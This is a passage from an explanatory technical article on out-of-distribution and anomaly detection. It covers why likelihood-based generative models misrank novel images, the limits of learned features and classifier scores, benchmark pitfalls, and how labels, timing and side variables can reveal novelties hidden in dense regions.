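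This also explains the direction of the effect. If the novel images filled more dimensions than the known ones, a high density would give them a high probability, and the model would generate them.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, because their models also assigned higher densities to novel images than to images the models had generated. This shows that a model's own distribution can combine high density with low probability, but not that the true distribution does. Under their account, the true density of novel images should be close to zero, so the model is wrong there, though only in a tiny volume. On this point they seem closer to Zhang and colleagues than they suggest.

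### Correcting for complexity

If simple images get high densities merely for being simple, a detector can subtract their simplicity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measure it with a standard image compressor. The method, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it, divides the compressed file size by the number of dimensions and combines the result with the model's log-likelihood. One way to write the score is

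score = (bits per dimension under the model) − (bits per dimension after compression)

with higher scores more suspicious. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 when compressed, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.4. The scores are −2.0 and −1.0, so the house number is now the more suspicious of the two. A model trained on photographs should describe photographs much more efficiently than a general-purpose compressor does, and it has less of an advantage on anything else.

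This is one of the likelihood ratios mentioned earlier, with the compressor as the stand-in for the novel distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why such ratios help. Averaged over novel data, the log of the model's density divided by the density r of the stand-in is

KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

and the entropy has cancelled out. Diffusion models need a correction too. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity affects their likelihoods dramatically and proposes a corrected ratio for them.

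Kamkari and colleagues instead combine density with an estimate of local dimension. For a flow, they count the independent directions in which a small change to the code noticeably changes the image. An input passes only if both its density and its local dimension are high. They compared the methods by AUROC on the same flows and included the easy pairings that earlier studies often left out.

| Method | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN novel | CIFAR-10 model, CelebA novel | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 novel | SVHN model, CelebA novel |
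|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Complexity correction | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ratio to a second flow | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Density and local dimension | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The complexity correction fixed the well-known failure but worsened detection in cases where density already worked. Zhang and colleagues' first proposition gives reason to expect this trade-off between novelties. Because of the trade-off, results on the hard pairings alone are misleading.

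The last row overstates how well the combined rule would work in practice, because each figure uses the best pair of thresholds at every false positive rate, and an engineer without examples of the novelty couldn't choose them. Density alone is the combined rule with the dimension threshold switched off, so the combination can't do worse than density by this measure, and its perfect record on the easy pairings is unsurprising. The improvement from 0.06 to 0.94 is still large, and a diffusion model also improved from 0.06 to 0.94.

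### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a problem that no improvement in the model can solve, because density changes when we describe the same data differently. If an invertible function f converts readings to new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

so it falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

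For example, suppose a sensor measures how strongly a machine vibrates, and the natural logarithm of its readings is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the machine is healthy. An engineer could record either the strength or its logarithm.

| | Strength 1.00 | Strength 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Density on the logarithmic scale | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Density on the original scale | 0.40 | 0.66 |

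Under the low-density rule, 0.37 is more suspicious on one scale and 1.00 is more suspicious on the other, though the machine and the vibrations are the same. The ranking changes only when the rescaling stretches values unevenly. A change of units doesn't affect it, since dividing all pixel values by 256, for example, lowers every image's score by the same 8 bits per dimension.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can produce practically any ranking of points by density. Requiring the data to follow a standard Gaussian in the new coordinates doesn't prevent this in two or more dimensions, because a transformation can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This undermines both typicality and the low-density rule, since they use only the density.

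Their most instructive case makes the density the same everywhere. In the running example, we can do this by replacing each reading with the fraction of known readings below it. Known readings then have a density of 1 everywhere from 0 to 1, so neither rule can distinguish one reading from another. But the process at 5 now puts nearly all its readings in the top 0.003% of the scale, while the process at 0 puts 90% of its readings in the middle 38%, so the first is still easy to detect and the second still hard. The difficulty depends on how much the distributions of novel and known readings overlap, which a change of coordinates doesn't alter.

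A change of coordinates doesn't alter the likelihood ratio either, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour ratios, despite the need for a stand-in. Methods that count readings in chosen regions are also unaffected by a change of coordinates, but the choice of regions is a guess about the novelty.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a point the known source can never produce has zero density in any coordinates, so no transformation can rank it above a possible one. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the pixels would make every image possible. If invisible noise can change the set of possible images, that set seems a poor basis for either argument.

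### Tables and learned features

Nearly all the evidence for the reversal comes from images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) looked for it in 47 tabular datasets, using a simple flow and flagging low densities. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.47. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the labelled anomalies were probably just hard to find. The flow had the highest average AUROC of all the methods, 0.86, compared with 0.84 for the runner-up. It also did better overall than the typicality test, which is somewhat less sensitive to low densities because it also guards against a reversal that is rare in these data.

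Kim and colleagues count a failure as a reversal only if most other detectors beat the flow and every detector that beats it does so by a substantial margin. This is strict because a single detector that barely beats the flow rules out a reversal. The strictness makes little difference here, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any table. Although reversals are rare, novelties in dense regions may not be. On four more tables the flow scored between 0.5 and 0.6, as one would expect if the anomalies largely overlap with the known data.

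One of the two reasons they give for the difference between tables and images is dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while images have thousands of dimensions, so a small entropy gap in each one adds up. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10 but with more classes, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. In the reverse pairing, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Using fewer dimensions weakened the effect in both directions, but 0.35 is still worse than chance, so dimension alone doesn't cause the reversal.

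Their other reason is that columns in a table are usually less correlated than neighbouring pixels. They estimate that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 11 independent ways, or 0.4% of their 3,072 dimensions. For several of the tables, the share was 39% to 81%. This agrees with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding about local pixel patterns, but the evidence is indirect, because such estimates tend to be too low when the true number is large.

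Other researchers have computed likelihood on learned features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, passed images through a pretrained encoder, a network that summarises an image as a list of features, and fitted a diffusion model to those features. Low likelihood then detected novel images about as well as the best existing methods. They conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed and that properties of pixel space cause the failures. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar experiment on features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to test whether using pixels caused the failures.

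Le Lan and Dinh's argument still applies to features, because their density depends on the encoder just as the density of pixels depends on the camera. Good results mean that, at least for the encoders and images in these experiments, the features of novel images happen to fall where those of known images are sparse.

The original dispute remains open. In May 2026, *The Signal in the Noise* still listed the typical set, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations. Typicality has since returned in other forms. *SCOPED* (2025) applies it to single images with diffusion models, on the grounds that one image with thousands of dimensions can act like a long sequence of samples. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a related score to pretrained features. The score combines the slope and curvature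 of the log density, and it stays fairly constant for known inputs but shifts for novel ones.

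## When learned features hide the novelty, and what other information reveals it

Learned features can also hide a novelty. A model may map a new kind of image to the middle of a known class, even when the image looks nothing like that class. This moves the novelty from a sparse region of the input space to a dense region of the feature space.

### How features create overlap

Suppose a machine makes two kinds of part, A and B, and two sensors measure each part. Readings from A centre on (−3, 0) and readings from B on (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each sensor. A classifier needs only the first sensor to separate A from B, because the second behaves the same for both. Suppose a fault then produces readings around (3, 5). Those are 5 standard deviations from B's mean on the second sensor, so one reading should be enough to expose the fault. But if the classifier keeps only the first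 sensor's value, the fault's readings are indistinguishable from B's.

Total variation measures how much the classifier has lost. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set S of values:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|

This is also the largest gap that any test of a single reading can achieve between its detection rate and its false positive rate. Between part B and the fault, it is 0.988 with both sensors and 0 with the first sensor alone. For any function f that turns inputs into features,

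TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where f(P) is the distribution of the features when the inputs come from P. The reason is that every rule about features is also a rule about inputs. "Flag the reading if its feature is above 4" flags a particular set of inputs, and the best rule on inputs does at least as well as that one. An invertible f loses nothing, which is why a change of coordinates left the overlap unchanged.

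The inequality limits the best possible test, but a particular detector can still improve when its features leave out information. A fault that showed up on only one of 100 sensors was very hard to detect with distance scores, and dropping the other 99 would have made it obvious. Good encoders help in the same way, by removing variation that would hide the novelty in a distance score, but they risk removing the novelty too.

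Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an idealised classifier must take that risk. They divide an input's features into those that determine its class and those that mark its domain, such as being an X-ray, and assume the two are independent. If all the training data come from one domain, the domain features don't help predict the class, so a representation that keeps as little as possible while still predicting the class keeps no information about the domain. Their example is a classifier that calls Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because it never needed to learn that dinosaurs aren't purple.

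Real networks don't compress their inputs this completely. Yang and colleagues report that classifiers trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits. FPR@95, a common measure in papers on image classifiers, is the percentage of novel images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known images pass. Despite its name, it is the rate of missed novelty at a false positive rate of 5%. Random guessing would miss 95%, so these networks had kept some information about the domain, but they still missed more than half of the digits, even though digits look nothing like medical scans.

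### What the usual scores return

An image classifier converts an image into features, and its last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit z_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_c) by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes. Two common novelty scores use only these outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability, and a low value suggests that the image is novel. Energy is −log Σ exp(z_c), and a high value suggests novelty. Other scores use the features directly, such as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre or the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

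For the two-part machine, the classifier's feature is the first sensor's value x, and the ideal logits are 3x for B and −3x for A. The scores below use 1,000 training readings of each part and k = 10.

| Feature value | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to tenth-nearest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the centre of B and of the fault | over 0.9999 | −9.0 | 0 | 0.013 |
| 0, midway between A and B | 0.50 | −0.7 | 3 | 0.44 |
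| 10, far beyond B | over 0.9999 | −30 | 7 | 4.7 |

The fault at 3 looks normal on all four scores, and would on any other function of x, because B produces the same values. A reading at 10 looks suspicious only on the distances. The classifier becomes more confident farther from the boundary between A and B, so a reading at 10 looks more familiar by energy than almost anything in the training data. A reading at 0 looks suspicious on all four scores, although it could be an unusual A or B.

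### The case against classifier-based detection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't reveal novelty that the learned features hide. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether its class is in doubt. Neither gives the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

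Their clearest demonstration uses a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. The features it produced for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

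To find out how often larger models lose the information, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on the features of four models that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both known and novel images, which no real detector has. Even the oracle made errors on difficult novelties. They call these errors irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

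A second kind of error occurs when the features contain the difference but the detector doesn't isolate the directions that show it. Li and colleagues used the novel images to reduce the features to between 32 and 256 directions, which raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one collection of novel images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

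Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a short explanation. Suppose novel features differ from known ones by a shift Δ. The squared Mahalanobis distance between the two centres is

|Δ|² Σ s_i / λ_i

where s_i is the fraction of the squared shift that lies along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of known features in that direction. Ordinary distance gives |Δ|² instead. Mahalanobis distance therefore discounts shifts in directions where known data vary a lot, while ordinary distance lets those directions drown out the rest. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) describes the second problem. Training concentrates the features in a few directions that separate the classes. These dominate the distances, so an input can lie close to a class in them and deviate unnoticed in the others. Known data alone don't settle which weighting to use, because they don't contain Δ.

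Confidence scores have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. Confidence separated these known images from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues also found images of striped textures that confidence scores could separate from known images no better than chance. Yet SPARKER detected small groups of striped images using a classifier's 1,000 outputs, so reducing those outputs to a single score loses at least some of the information that reveals novelty.

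Across 14 models and three collections of novel images, MSP missed 66.5% of the novel images on average. Confidence scores did worse when Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs written from image captions, each of four scores missed at least 95% of the pairs, which is no better than guessing.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks measure uncertainty about the model itself, and this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate. In an experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse with more training data, until it was little better than with a single ordinary model. Such methods can identify regions with too few examples, but this doesn't help when a new process appears where examples are plentiful.

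Balachandran presents his results as complementary to this argument. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a class held out of training, no detector fitted to known data alone scored above 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.88. In most of his other tests with similar classes, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10. Li and colleagues are right that the detectors' scores measure something other than novelty, but calling the approach misspecified overstates the problem. How much the mismatch hurts detection depends on the novelty, and Li and colleagues' own results improve with scale. On ImageNet-OOD, a hard collection of new classes, MSP missed 77% of the images with a standard ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest model they tested.

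### The Invisible Gorilla study

If overlap depends on the features, an object that looks more unusual to a person may be harder for a detector to find. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a systematic case of this in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

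The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained them. They sorted the marks and charts by how closely their colour matched the reddish lesions. The full study covered 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, seven benchmarks and three network designs.

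Most methods detected the lesion-coloured objects more easily. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. Methods that use the network's internal features lost 7.1 percentage points on average when the colour was unlike the lesions, while methods based on the classifier's output lost 1.5. The missed cases also mattered for diagnosis, because classification accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink.

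Photographs with black ink might differ from those with red ink in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally. The difference remained for most methods. A test on chest X-rays provides stronger evidence, because it changed what the networks had learned while keeping the novel objects the same. The networks were trained to identify enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the novelty was a small square covering 1% of the image. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, with an average AUROC difference of 6.3% between the brightest and darkest. After the researchers darkened the heart in every image and retrained the networks, dark squares were easier to detect, by 4.3%.

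Their explanation fits the formula above, which discounts shifts along high-variance directions. Differences in ink colour tended to lie along these directions, though the correlation was moderate (0.47). Anthony and colleagues used the chart images to identify the five directions most sensitive to colour, then removed them before testing on ink. This noticeably narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. Randomly changing colours during training was less reliable, helping some methods and hurting others.

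The study undermines the assumption that novelties become harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. It doesn't contradict the rule about dense regions, because that rule concerns the space in which the detector works. Black ink can look very strange in a photograph and still produce features at an ordinary distance from the known ones. (The benchmarks on industrial parts showed the same pattern, but they contained only 16 and 18 images with ink.)

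### Benchmarks with similar classes

Researchers call novel classes that resemble the known ones near-OOD, and very different classes far-OOD. For ImageNet, the usual near-OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and a common far-OOD dataset is iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Most detectors miss a much larger share of near-OOD images than far-OOD images. In one set of results in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), GEN, a score based on the classifier's outputs, missed 12% of iNaturalist images, 49% of NINCO images and 69% of SSB-hard images.

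Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. Novel images usually come from a different source than the known ones, so a detector can respond to differences in how people collected the photographs. The same paper attributes an inflated gain in OOD detection to this kind of cue. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, avoid this problem by taking their novel images from ImageNet's own validation set, where some images are mislabelled and belong to none of the 1,000 classes. They checked 2,597 candidates with reverse image search, descriptions from an AI model and up to three human annotators. They kept 655, including a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

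Of all the pairings of eight classifiers with 21 detectors, the best missed 64.4% of these images. Every combination in the full study, which also included models trained on paired images and text, missed at least 51%. The collection is hard partly by design, because every image had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. It tests novelty in dense regions well, but its miss rates are a poor estimate of how often detectors fail on ordinary new objects.

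A faulty benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents. The supposedly novel class, memos, was also in the training data, so the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He then checked 24 standard pairs of image collections and found no sign of this mistake. One pair, which used CIFAR-10 as the novelty for a model trained on CIFAR-100, did trigger his warning test, but only because CIFAR-100's narrower classes already cover much of what CIFAR-10 contains.

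Better classifiers don't necessarily make better detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined so slightly that it is safer to say extra accuracy stopped helping. Some techniques for raising accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, did compress the features and increase the overlap between known and novel inputs. New classes similar to the known ones were the hardest kind of novelty for these detectors too.

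### Features from other layers and models

An earlier layer may still retain the difference between novel and known images if the last layer has discarded it. The GRAM detector computes statistics from layers throughout the network. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, it separated novel images from known ones with an AUROC of 0.90, whether or not the classifier had labelled the known images correctly. MSP's AUROC was 0.91 when the known images were correctly labelled and 0.68 when they were mislabelled, because MSP tends to flag difficult known images as novel.

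A second model can supply features that the first never learned. Yang and colleagues compared a classifier trained on a single domain with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images, and measured how many novel images each missed.

| Features | Novel images from another domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned on the domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Pretrained network, nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 79.7% |

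DINOv2's features and the classifier's features have different strengths, so Yang and colleagues use both. Their detector first rejects any image that is farther from its fiftieth-nearest neighbour in DINOv2's feature space than 99% of training images are. It then applies an ordinary detector to the classifier's features. This fixes the failure on other domains, but detecting a new class in the same domain still depends on the second stage, where the classifier is weak.

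Combining signals can also help with similar classes. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal from a subspace of the features to existing scores. For one ImageNet classifier, this improved the weaker score much more, raising energy's average AUROC on near collections from 0.65 to 0.78 and GEN's from 0.83 to 0.85.

Features have to match what the user counts as new, so more detailed features aren't always better. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a density model that represents every breed makes a typical dog look 100 times as suspicious as a typical cat, which is useless to someone who wants to detect other animals.

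### Example outliers in training

When the features contain the difference but the detector doesn't know where to look, examples of novelties can help. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on known images and a separate collection of outliers at once, minimising

(classification error on known images) + α × (departure from equal class probabilities on outliers)

The second term makes the classifier unsure about anything that resembles the outliers, and α sets its importance. Another approach adds an extra class called "other". With equal numbers of known examples and outliers, an ideal classifier that separates the two gives an input a probability of being known of

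p(x) / (p(x) + r(x))

where r is the density of the outliers. This ranks inputs by r(x)/p(x), so the outliers are one more stand-in for the novel distribution. If none of them fall near the new process, the classifier has no reason to flag it.

Li and colleagues tested the extra class by training a network on photographs of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as novel because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They also found that outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, and that accuracy on altered versions of the known classes fell by more than 10%. Training a network to be less confident on unfamiliar images also makes it less confident on unfamiliar pictures of known classes, such as cats.

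Suitable outliers can be hard to obtain. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting defects from recordings of industrial machines, where a large, varied collection of outliers may not exist, and argues that detectors should be able to use however many examples are available. A few recordings of a real fault may be more useful than a huge collection of unrelated sounds, but they help only with faults that someone has already encountered.

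### Labels, timing and side variables

Dropping a variable from the features can't increase total variation, so recording another variable can't reduce it. The added variable only has to behave differently when the new process is running. Choosing it doesn't require anticipating the novelty, as choosing example outliers does.

Correct labels are one such variable. In the two-part machine, the classifier mislabels 0.13% of healthy parts. Suppose the fault produces 2% of the parts, and inspectors record these as neither A nor B. The classifier is then wrong about all of them, and its error rate rises to 2.1%. In a random sample of 150 parts, inspectors would find about three errors, compared with 0.2 on a healthy machine. A healthy machine would produce three or more errors in only about one in 800 such samples. The faulty parts' features place them in a dense region, but errors on healthy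 parts are so rare that evidence of the fault accumulates as quickly as it would in a sparse region. If the classifier already mislabelled 2% of healthy parts, it would take about 460 inspections for the excess errors to reach three standard deviations.

Labels don't help reveal novelty if the classifier's answer is still right, or if the inspectors must choose between A and B. Errors can also rise for other reasons. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. In their illustration, two known classes move closer to the boundary between them, where a classifier will probably make more mistakes.

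Timing is easier to obtain, because most systems already record it. In the running example, the narrow process at 0 supplies 2% of readings and took about 19,500 readings to detect. If every fiftieth part comes from the same worn mould, an engineer can group the readings by their position in the cycle. After 1,000 readings, each position has 20. About 8 of the 20 should be within 0.5 of the centre, but at the worn mould's position about 18 will be. The chance of 18 or more at a position with an unworn mould is about 2 in a million, which is conclusive even after checking all 50 positions. A burst of 20 novel readings in a row would stand out just as clearly. Timing doesn't help if the novel readings arrive at random.

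Other side variables work by narrowing the comparison. *Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High-Density Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2020) mentions a temperature measured in Celsius but reported in Fahrenheit, an error that may be impossible to detect without extra information such as the previous year's data. A January day at −5 °C, for example, would appear as 23. In a temperate city, 23 is ordinary over the whole year but absurd for January, so taking the date into account moves the reading from a dense region to a sparse one.

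Extra variables add noise to distance scores, so comparing data from similar conditions, such as January with January, works better than adding every available column to a single distance.

### High-density anomalies

Foorthuis studied records that look normal on some variables and deviate on others. He calls them high-density anomalies, "deviant occurrences that hide in normality". A fraudster has good reason to produce such records, because a tax return with one odd entry among typical amounts may go unnoticed, while a return full of strange values attracts attention.

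Ordinary detectors can find these records but tend to rank them below isolated ones, which in a large dataset may be thousands of harmless extremes. Foorthuis's main algorithm, Iterative Partial Push, filters the isolated records out:

1. It runs an ordinary anomaly detector on all the variables.
2. It runs the detector again on the numerical variables alone, which shows how isolated each record is.
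3. It takes the most anomalous 1% from the first run and removes any that are also among the most isolated in the second. The second list is longer when the data are noisy. The records that remain get the highest ranks.
4. It repeats this with the top 2%, the top 3% and so on for 100 rounds, ranking only records that it has not ranked before. Records that never get a rank this way go at the end.

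(The published pseudocode takes the symmetric difference of the two lists in step 3. That would also let in isolated records from the second list, so simple removal seems to be what he intended.)

One of Foorthuis's test sets has 25,853 records with three numerical variables and a colour. Most red records form one cluster and most blue records another, with many stray points around them. He placed two blue records in the red cluster and four red ones in the blue cluster. Iterative Partial Push ranked these six above everything else, while a nearest-neighbour detector ranked only one in its top 40 and two in its top 100. In another set with 22 such anomalies, Iterative Partial Push ranked all 22 at the top, and the nearest-neighbour detector ranked two in its top 22.

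These tests suit the method, since Foorthuis made the anomalies clear-cut. He built the datasets himself because no public dataset had labelled examples. He also ran the algorithm on 304,726 real income records. It picked out cases in the dense centre, whereas an ordinary detector mainly picked isolated ones, but nobody knows which of the cases it picked were errors or fraud. A simpler method, which averages a record's anomaly score with the density around it, worked on most of the artificial datasets but failed on one.

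High-density anomalies differ from a novel process in a dense region because each is a single record that a variable already in the data separates from its neighbours. A blue record in the red cluster is in a dense region only if we ignore colour. With colour included, it lies where almost no known records fall, so one observation can be enough to identify it. The narrow process at 0 has no such variable to separate it. *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) notes that every type of anomaly in its classification can have a high-density counterpart when another subspace is considered.

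### When no remedy can work

Sometimes the novel process matches a known one on everything the system records, including labels, timing and side variables. For example, a second mould might replace the first at random moments and make identical parts. The total variation distance between the two processes is then 0, and so is the distance between their features under any model. Every test therefore reports novelty equally often whether or not the new process is present, however many readings it examines.

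A near match takes a large sample to detect. If the novel process supplies a share ε of n independent readings, then for any test

power ≤ false positive rate + n × ε × TV

where TV is the total variation between the novel process and the known data. With a share of 2% and a total variation of 0.001, 1,000 readings can raise the power of a test by at most 2 percentage points above its false positive rate. A better detector can't change that limit, but a measurement on which the two processes differ can. For the second mould, stamping a mould number on each part would be enough.
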